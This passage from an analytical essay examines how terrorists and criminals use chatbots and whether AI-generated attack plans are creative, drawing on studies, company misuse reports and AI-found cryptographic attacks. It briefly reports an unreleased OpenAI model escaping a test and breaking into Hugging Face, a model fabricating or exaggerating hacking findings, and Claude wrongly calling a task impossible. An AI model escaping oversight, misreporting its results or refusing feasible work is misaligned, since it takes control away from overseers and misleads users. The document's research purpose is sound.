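The study's best-known example combined a human idea with a chatbot's advice. Boko Haram fighters were dying in the defensive trenches of Nigerian army bases when they attacked on motorcycles. A commander saw a film in which a motorcycle jumped a bridge and asked a chatbot how his men could do something similar. *The handler was the app*, by the newsletter writer dexteringram, gives the fullest account of what followed. The chatbot returned a series of steps, mechanics modified the motorcycles, the riders practised, and the group captured a base.

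| Contribution | Source |
|---|---|
| The problem | The army's trenches |
| The image of a jumping motorcycle | A film |
| Seeing that it applied to the trenches | The commander |
| Advice on how to do it | The chatbot |
| Changes to the motorcycles | Mechanics |
| The skill to make the jump | Riders, after practice |

The third step looks most like an idea. The commander noticed that a stunt in a film resembled his own problem, which is a rare traceable case of the reasoning by analogy that Martha Crenshaw described. No chatbot had proposed the analogy, and the request already outlined the solution.

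The chatbot helped make this outline workable. In stage models of creativity, such help falls partly under gathering information and partly under planning how to carry out an idea. It is a real contribution, since many ideas fail without it. But an experienced motorcycle rider could probably have given similar advice, and nobody knows whether the group had one. The mechanics must already have understood motorcycles to act on the chatbot's answer.

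The fighter's remark about trial and error needs qualifying, because The Decoder reports that men died in training for the jumps. The chatbot may have reduced the number of failed attempts, but the riders still had to acquire tacit knowledge by practising.

A researcher coding this attack from a news report would record a motorcycle assault on a military base, a common kind of attack in the region. The record would show neither the ingenuity nor the use of AI. Most methods of measuring innovation in attack records would therefore miss this kind of use, and even if the records showed no jump in novel attacks since 2023, that would not prove AI had no effect.

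### Twelve plots in Europe and North America

Boko Haram is an army in a civil war, with mechanics, training grounds and commanders that plotters in Europe and North America usually lack. Europol's *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026) reports that most terrorist attacks and plots in the European Union in 2025 involved people acting alone or in small groups. A chatbot could be more useful to someone who has no colleagues to ask.

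*“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (October 2026), by Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova of the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research centre in The Hague, analyses twelve violent plots in which chatbots supported the plotters and compares them with what experts had expected. It leaves out the much larger number of cases in which extremists use AI only for propaganda. Little is often known about the role AI played in a case. Police in Montreal, for example, allege that a teenager they arrested in August 2026 used AI, possibly to plan a school attack, but they have not released the details, so nobody outside the investigation can judge whether the AI made any difference.

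The ICCT has identified at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 that involved generative AI. That is a small number compared with the 45 terrorist attacks and 486 arrests for terrorism-related offences that Europol counted in the EU alone in 2025. The figures are not directly comparable, since an arrest need not involve a plot and the ICCT covers a different area and period. But even if the ICCT missed many cases, many attackers apparently either did not use a chatbot or used one without anyone noticing.

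Tech Against Terrorism has a longer list, with more than 30 public cases across at least 11 AI tools, partly because it also includes mass violence without a terrorist motive. It links these cases to more than 70 deaths. These people died in attacks where the attacker had used AI, but some or all of them might have died even if the attacker had not used it.

In an early case, a truck exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel on January 1, 2025. Police said that the driver, Matthew Livelsberger, had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and the sheriff called this a game-changer. The case proves that an attacker used a chatbot, but it is poor evidence that the chatbot made him more dangerous. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already public on the internet, along with warnings against illegal acts. Livelsberger was also a serving special forces soldier, so he probably needed less help than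 most people.

The same morning, an attacker inspired by Islamic State drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans. Broekaert and Clarke note that he had used smart glasses to study the area beforehand. A person with an ordinary phone could have filmed the same streets, and vehicle-ramming was already a familiar method. In both cities, a new tool helped the attacker prepare a familiar type of attack. ABC News reports that gunmen also used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada, which are even clearer examples because a shooting needs no new method.

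Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, draw on the publication Militant Wire's database of that year's plots. They found plotters using AI to learn about, visualise and refine tactics. As described, the plotters were improving existing methods rather than inventing new ones, which agrees with Juelich's interviews and with most of what the attack records show about terrorists before AI.

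The surge in Broekaert and Webber's title may reflect the general growth in chatbot use. They point out that ChatGPT gained users faster than any earlier consumer application. As more people use chatbots, more plotters will too, so AI would turn up in more plots even if it were useless to them. Investigators found search engines and mobile phones in a growing share of plots for the same reason. A useful comparison would set plotters' use of AI against how often people of the same age and country use it for other purposes.

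Plot files also cover only the people whom police caught or who carried out an attack. Chatbots keep records of conversations, which may give a plotter away. In an invented group of 100 plotters, half use a chatbot. If police catch 40 per cent of those who do and 20 per cent of those who don't, AI will appear in two-thirds of the police files. If AI instead helps people avoid detection and the rates are reversed, it will appear in only a third.

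### What the companies have found

AI companies can see the requests of people who were never arrested, which police and researchers cannot. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published reports on users who tried to do harm. Most of these reports concern computer crime, fraud and propaganda. A language model can do more of the work in these than in a bombing, because the work is done on a computer.

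The earlier reports mostly describe people carrying out old methods faster. In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, published in January 2025, Google's threat intelligence group found that government-backed hackers used its model for research, fixing code and writing text, and saw no sign that they were developing new capabilities. OpenAI reached much the same conclusion that October in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, writing that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods to work faster. By then the company had shut down more than 40 networks in under two years. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to run them. This is one of the few figures in these reports on how AI helps defenders, though it counts uses, not money lost or saved.

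Anthropic's reports from the second half of 2025 describe a larger change. In August the company said that one criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money to keep it private. Data extortion is an old crime, but according to Anthropic, one person could now do work that would previously have required a team. The same report described someone who sold ransomware (programs that lock a victim's files until the victim pays) but apparently lacked the skill to write it unaided. If Anthropic is right, these are cases of uplift in the strict sense, but the company inferred the seller's lack of skill from the conversations and could not test it.

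In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by a Chinese state agency had used the same tool against about thirty organisations and had got into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions. The hackers relied mostly on standard, publicly available tools. The AI sometimes exaggerated its findings or made them up, so people had to check them. The campaign is a better example of organisational innovation than of tactical innovation, because its novelty lay in how the attackers divided the work.

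By mid-2026 there was at least one clear exception to the pattern of AI only speeding up old methods. Testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), citing Google's threat reports, describes a criminal group's use of AI to develop a zero-day exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw unknown to the software's maker. It was the only such case the witness could confirm at the time. The exploit was new in history as well as to the people who used it, though it belonged to a familiar type. It is also an unusually clear example of how novelty decays, since such an exploit works only until the maker learns of the flaw and users install the fix. Whether such an exploit counts as creative or as machine-assisted recombination is a separate dispute.

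Physical weapons have been harder to build. According to ABC News, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. Building a missile requires parts, testing and practical skill as well as information. The case fits a long history of terrorists who lacked the tacit knowledge their plans required.

The companies' reports have two weaknesses that the other evidence doesn't. First, each company sees only its own users, and a person it bans can switch to a rival or to an open model that nobody monitors. ABC News has reported, for example, that the FBI found people using an open-source AI tool to automate computer intrusions. Second, the companies choose which cases to publish, and a report about catching a sophisticated attacker makes a company look vigilant. This doesn't make the reports false, but a selection of striking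 cases can't show how common misuse is or how much of it the company missed.

### The missing comparison

None of this evidence shows what the same people would have done without AI. The GAO knows what its investigators obtained from chatbots, but not what they could have found in a library. Juelich's interviewees remember what they asked, but can only guess how they would otherwise have solved the problem. Investigators working from police files or company logs do not consider the question, because their job is to establish what somebody did.

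*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), by Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND, used a better design. Teams planned a biological attack on paper, some with the internet alone and others with the internet and a language model. Experts rated the plans and found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups. The study was small and the models are now three years out of date, so a repetition might give a different result. But if the GAO had included at least one team without a chatbot in each of its scenarios, it could have based its claim about weeks or months on more than an estimate.

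Field evidence could also come closer to a comparison, because Boko Haram's units presumably did not all start using AI at the same time. If researchers knew when different units started, they could check whether the earlier adopters also began winning more of their battles earlier, although better-run units may have adopted AI first. Juelich's interviews might supply some of the dates. Such a study would still measure success rather than invention, and researchers would need to read detailed accounts of the attacks to find changes as small as a modified motorcycle.

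The evidence so far is uneven. The evidence that AI saves time in research and planning is fairly good, because the test, the plot files and the company reports all support it and there is an obvious reason why it should. Juelich's interviews make it plausible that AI also takes the place of an expert in solving practical problems. There is only weak evidence that AI has given attackers new ideas for their own kind of attack, and the clearest example, the zero-day exploit, comes from computer crime.

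### Slow adoption or underestimated adoption?

On July 10, 2026, the day the Cambridge programme published Juelich's study, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, published a more sceptical assessment, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*. Subrahmanian (2026) calls AI's effect on terrorism "cumulative rather than revolutionary" and expects AI to make propaganda, recruitment and planning easier, but also to strengthen counter-terrorism tools.

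Wells (2025) wrote in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* that terrorists had been relatively slow to adopt AI and had used it mainly to improve what they already did. Juelich disputes this. In a statement reported by HSToday, she said that the extent of adoption had been "significantly underestimated", and her study describes AI use that began in 2023 and soon had dedicated units and training.

She is probably right about Boko Haram. Earlier researchers relied largely on extremists' publications or court cases, and a group fighting in rural Nigeria would leave few traces in either. But one movement is not enough evidence of how quickly terrorists in general adopted AI. Boko Haram had an Islamic State network to train it, territory where it could experiment and a war that gave it practical problems every week. A group without these might have had little use for a chatbot beyond making posters.

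The two sides disagree less about novelty. Juelich herself says that the group's use of AI "remains conventional", according to The Decoder, and Small Wars Journal (2026) reports her view that AI's help today may be limited to planning attacks and solving technical problems. She worries about the combination of enthusiasm for AI and openness to weapons that could kill on a large scale. Her warning is about the future, and the failed missile project in Yemen suggests that being open to such weapons is not enough to get them.

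Theory also gives a reason to expect wide use without much invention. Broekaert and Clarke cite Audrey Kurth Cronin's finding that violent groups tend to adopt technologies that are cheap, easy to get, simple to use and work well with other new technologies. Chatbots fit that description. But Broekaert and Clarke warn against technological determinism, the assumption that the existence of a tool explains what people do with it. A group's goals, leaders and circumstances still determine whether it does anything new with a tool.

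Cumulative gains from AI can still cause harm. Suppose, for illustration, that AI raised the success rate of a group's raids from 30 to 35 per cent. If the group carried out 200 raids a year, ten more would succeed. No single raid would look different, so an analyst watching for a revolutionary attack would miss the change. Commercial drones spread through the Sahel in much the same way.

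## Whether AI-generated harmful plans are creative or merely recombinant

The attack plans that GAO investigators obtained from chatbots used information that was already public. Some critics of AI go further and deny that a language model's plan could ever be creative, however surprising. Some argue that a model only rearranges what people have written, and others that it has no aims of its own. These arguments need separate answers, because evidence that a model can produce something new does not show that it has aims.

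### The argument from recombination

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text in existing writing, so what it can tell a user about locks or bank transfers comes largely from people who wrote about them first. On this view, a chatbot's harmful plan only recombines their work, and any originality in it belongs to them. The psychologist Mark Runco, who co-wrote the much-cited article on the standard definition of creativity, argued in *AI Can Only Produce Artificial Creativity* (2023) that such output only imitates creativity. Since new and useful output would meet the standard definition, Runco proposed adding two requirements, authenticity and intention, which he thinks a machine cannot meet.

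Human attackers also recombine earlier methods. Experts convened by Rasmussen and Hafez found that terrorist innovation is mostly a gradual synthesis of them. If recombination ruled out creativity, hardly any attack in history would count as creative, and a critic cannot fairly apply that rule only to chatbots.

The critic might reply that people also learn directly from the world. A thief who has watched a building for a week knows things that nobody has written down. This difference may explain why some plans from chatbots would fail, but it concerns where a plan's parts come from, not whether joining them is creative. The difference is also shrinking, because some AI systems can now run experiments and use the results, which no person wrote.

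### What a stronger contrast would need

Human attackers seldom show what Boden calls transformational creativity. Even the September 11 attacks, which looked transformational to people who assumed that hijackers wanted to land, used a method that many others had already imagined. A critic who argued that models show only Boden's other two kinds, combinational and exploratory creativity, would therefore not distinguish them from most human attackers.

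The critic would also have to state the rules of the conceptual space before seeing a model's plan. Otherwise, the critic could dismiss almost any transformation as exploration by describing a larger space afterwards. For instance, crashing a hijacked plane breaks the rules of hijacking as people understood them in 2000, but it falls within the space of everything a person could do with a plane.

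A more modest contrast is between combining distant elements and combining closely related ones. The Boko Haram commander who saw a motorcycle stunt in a film and thought of the army's trenches made a fairly distant connection, and the chatbot then supplied steps for carrying it out. If people usually made the distant connections and models the near ones, researchers could measure the difference. One story cannot establish that pattern, especially as the commander apparently never asked the chatbot to suggest ideas.

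### Attacks that AI found in technical fields

An early example of AI proposing new means of harm comes from drug discovery. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and three colleagues, describes an experiment to see whether someone could misuse a model that designs medicines. In less than six hours, the model proposed 40,000 molecules that it scored as dangerously toxic. Some were known chemical weapons, and many others appeared to be new. The researchers made none of them and the scores were predictions, so some of the molecules might have turned out to be harmless or impossible to make. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the molecules were new than that they would be effective.

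Cryptography supplies stronger evidence. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving that data is authentic, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview then found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as people had thought, which removes much of HAWK's appeal.

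The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited before. Earlier researchers had proved that finding such a symmetry efficiently would make an attack possible, but they had not established whether anyone could find one efficiently in HAWK. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) writes that the attack "does not invent fundamentally new mathematics" and extends well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. In Boden's terms, this is exploration with some recombination. The attack meets the standard definition of creativity because it was new and worked.

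Green also gives the critics some support. He wrote in July 2026 that models had not yet shown the groundbreaking intuition they would need to make real progress against the messier ciphers that protect most stored and transmitted data. That was a judgment about one field at one time, but later results can at least confirm or refute it.

In December 2026 the concern shifted to cryptography already in use. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found flaws in some of the methods that secure internet traffic. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. The companies say that the public faces no immediate threat from the flaws and that the newer American standards for resisting quantum computers do not have them.

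The announcement is strong evidence that AI can find serious weaknesses missing from the public literature, but it doesn't show how creative the models were, because the companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The models may have extended familiar tools, as Claude did with HAWK, or done something much more unusual.

The companies told the US government first and now intend to move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. They are trying to make any new attack obsolete before an attacker can use it.

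### Why cheap checking helps

Anyone with the right program can check the HAWK attack. A researcher chooses a key for a weakened version of the scheme, runs the program and learns within hours whether it recovers the key.

A check of this kind helps a model discard bad ideas without waiting for a person, which is valuable because models often misjudge their own ideas. When two copies of Claude worked on the central idea for the HAWK attack, one rejected it too early as infeasible, while the other found a way to make it work. Claude then built a test that ran the whole attack from start to finish.

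Claude's work on AES, one of the most widely used ciphers, shows how much slower progress is without such a test. Claude improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, but the improved attack still needs far too much computing for anyone to run. Claude found the improvement in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it was right. Green questions how large the gain would be in practice. He warns that models are much better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones, and he thinks checking those results is the new bottleneck.

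To see how much an accurate check helps, suppose that a model proposes 5,000 attacks, of which five would work. A perfect automatic test would pick out those five. If the only check were another model that accepted all five and a third of the rest, 1,670 proposals would pass, and only one in 334 of them would work. (OpenAI's o3 accepted a third of the deliberately broken tax strategies that Blair-Stanek and colleagues showed it.)

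Someone planning a physical attack has no comparable test. A trial takes materials, people and a private place, and it may injure those running it or attract the police. PIRA needed years of such trials to improve its mortars. A computer simulation can check some of the engineering, but the programmer has to assume how guards or passengers will behave. HAWK was an easier target in this respect because its full specification was public and could not change while Claude worked on it.

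The toxic molecules fall between these cases, since a program could score them in seconds but only a laboratory could show whether the scores were right. Online fraud may be closer to cryptography, because a swindler can send many versions of a message and count the replies, though some recipients will report the attempt.

### Who is the creator?

The argument from agency would apply even if all of a model's ideas were new and brilliant. A snowflake may be new and beautiful, but we don't call the weather creative, because it has no aims. If creativity requires a maker with aims and a model has none, its output can only resemble a creative product. Boden separated the question of whether a computer can appear creative from whether it really is, and regarded the second as a philosophical question that experiments alone could not answer.

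Malevolent creativity requires an intention to harm. When a terrorist asks a chatbot for a plan, that intention is the terrorist's, and d'Amato and colleagues write of the harm "sought by AI's human partners". The creator is harder to identify and might be the user, the user and the model together, or nobody.

It makes sense to credit the user with the creativity in the motorcycle case, because the commander had the idea before turning to a chatbot. A user deserves little credit if they type in a goal and receive a method they could not have thought of and may not understand, just as we wouldn't normally call a client creative for hiring an inventive architect.

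Claude's work on AES shows that an aim and an idea can come from different sources. Claude first argued that the task was impossible, and later began switching to a different cipher. A researcher who was not an expert in cryptography supplied the goal and sent a few short messages telling Claude to keep looking for something worth publishing. According to Anthropic, Claude produced the main mathematical idea several days later.

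The most natural answer here is to credit Claude and the researcher as a pair. This fits how psychologists study teams, where no single member need have had the whole idea. But the usual comparison is with colleagues who share a goal, and it is doubtful that Claude shared one with the researcher in that sense. Even accounts of HAWK differ in how they divide the credit. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes a model that helped to find the flaw, whereas Anthropic sometimes credits its researchers, using Claude, and sometimes Claude itself.

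The remaining possibility, a creative product without a creator, sounds odd but causes few practical problems. Under the functional model, investigators evaluate the product, so they don't have to decide who deserves credit for a plan. They can ask what a defender needs to know first: whether the plan is new and whether it would work.

Sometimes no user intends the harm. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Nobody seems to have wanted the break-in. If the method was new, "negative creativity" would therefore describe it better than "malevolent creativity".

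### Can an unused plan be effective?

A plan that stays on paper has not harmed anyone, so it is hard to call effective. Gaut avoids this problem by asking only whether the plan is good of its kind. Pearson explains that Hills and Bird object that any product belongs to many kinds and may be a good example of one and a poor example of another. They add that the most relevant kind is usually the one its maker intended.

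The GAO's plans illustrate the difficulty. They were feasible but had never been tried as attacks. The investigators wanted them only to test chatbots' safeguards, and the plans worked very well for that purpose because each one showed that a chatbot could be made to help. By the functional model's standard, the plans were therefore effective, even though nobody meant to carry them out.

Anyone assessing the danger of an attack plan has to estimate its effectiveness, as with the foiled plot in Gaut's example. Experts who call a plan feasible must guess what the defender would do, so "feasible" means only that the plan has some chance of working against the defender they had in mind.

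The GAO's plans and the HAWK attack give different answers to the same questions:

| Question | The GAO's plans | The HAWK attack |
|---|---|---|
| Is it new? | The information was not, and nobody rated how original the arrangement was | Yes, in the published literature, though it extends known tools |
| Is it effective? | Experts helped to judge it feasible, but nobody tried it | Yes, in a test against a weakened version |
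| Whose aim is it? | The investigators', who were testing safeguards | Anthropic's researchers', who were looking for weaknesses |

Only the HAWK attack clearly meets the standard definition of creativity. Neither example is malevolent creativity, because nobody involved intended harm. If a terrorist had obtained one of the GAO's plans, the text would have been the same but the intention behind it would have been malevolent. Malevolence depends on the intentions of the people who request or use a plan, which may not be evident from the plan itself.

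### Tests that could settle part of the dispute

Blind ratings would test whether models' plans are less original than people's. Researchers could collect plans from models and from people with internet access, then rewrite them all in one style so the wording doesn't reveal their source. Experts would rate novelty and feasibility separately. Some of the plans should describe little-known historical methods, to show how often the experts mistake an old idea for a new one.

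In a comparison of plans by models and people, each side should submit the same number, since a model can produce a thousand in the time a person needs for ten, and the best of a thousand has an unfair advantage. The plans would have to concern something safer than terrorism, such as tax loopholes or cheating in a game. If experts rated the models' plans as highly for novelty as the people's, there would be little difference to explain by saying that models merely recombine existing ideas.

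Even experts may not recognise an idea from an obscure source. Researchers could also train a model only on text from before a certain date and see whether it proposes methods that people devised later. They would have to count its bad proposals too, because a model that made enough proposals would eventually hit on those methods by chance.

The September 11 attacks would be a poor subject for this test. A model trained on text up to August 2001 could have read about the 1994 plan to crash a French airliner into the Eiffel Tower, so if it proposed a similar attack, it might only be repeating an old idea. A failure to propose one would also be hard to interpret, because a model trained on less text may be less capable.

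Unsolved technical problems avoid some of these difficulties. Claude cannot have copied the HAWK attack from the published literature, because it was not there. Researchers could make the test harder by withholding the earlier proof that a suitable symmetry would make an attack possible, and seeing whether a model still thought to look for such a symmetry. Anthropic and academics at three universities have built CryptanalysisBench, a set of ciphers on which anyone can test a model. A model could score highly through skill alone, so it would show originality only by going beyond the best published attacks.

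These tests could weaken the argument from recombination, but not the argument from agency. A critic who thinks creativity requires a maker with aims can accept that a model's plan is entirely original and still deny that the model was being creative.

### Existing and new routes to harm

An attack does not have to be new to do harm, as shootings with ordinary rifles show, but novelty matters to defenders because they build most of their defences for methods they already know. If AI helps more people use a familiar method, defenders may need more of the guards, filters or checks they already have, but if it produces a new method, the right defence may not exist yet.

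AI companies have to consider a similar difference when they decide how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model High if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and Critical if it poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Models rated High need strong safeguards before release, and those rated Critical also need them during development.

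In biology, for example, a model would be rated High if it gave beginners substantial help in creating a known threat. It would be rated Critical if it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, connected to suitable equipment, it could complete the whole process for a known threat without human help. The Critical level therefore covers greater autonomy as well as greater novelty.

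OpenAI also uses "new" more broadly than creativity researchers do. It tracks a type of danger only if the harm is "net new", meaning that the same kind of person could not cause it at the same scale or cost with tools from about 2021. An old method can meet that condition if AI lets beginners use it. A plan made entirely from public information could also meet it, but showing this would require measuring uplift, which the GAO's test did not do. Most bombings would also fall well below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

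OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two ways for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or it can devise "novel strategies for cyberattacks" and carry them out when given only a general goal. OpenAI first applied the Critical level in September 2026, to its Astra model. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High for cybersecurity.

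The finding in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) closely follows the first definition. Exploiting an unknown flaw is a familiar type of attack, even though each flaw is new to the defender. Astra was apparently unprecedented in how many systems it could attack and how little guidance it needed, so its rating does not prove that it had invented a new type of attack. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra two days later with stronger protections against harmful use.

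Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework covers only dangers that are specific, measurable and already identified. This is a particular problem for new routes to harm, since nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined. OpenAI considers novel cyber operations generally the most serious kind because they are "unpredictable and scarce", which also makes them hard to test for. General tests, such as asking a model to break into an unfamiliar system by any means, would help, but somebody still has to choose the system.

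In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by August the company was rewriting the document, which mostly dates from 2023, because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds.

Meta's framework partly inspired OpenAI's conditions for tracking a danger, including the "net new" requirement. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have given novelty less weight. In the spring 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set its thresholds for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons mainly by who would benefit. The lower threshold covered help to people with a basic technical education. The higher one covered help to state weapons programmes, and designing novel weapons was only one example of such help. Under Google DeepMind's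 September 2025 framework, the test was how much expected harm a model would add in set scenarios. Under either approach, a plan with nothing new in it could matter as much as an original one if it helped someone who could not have managed without it.
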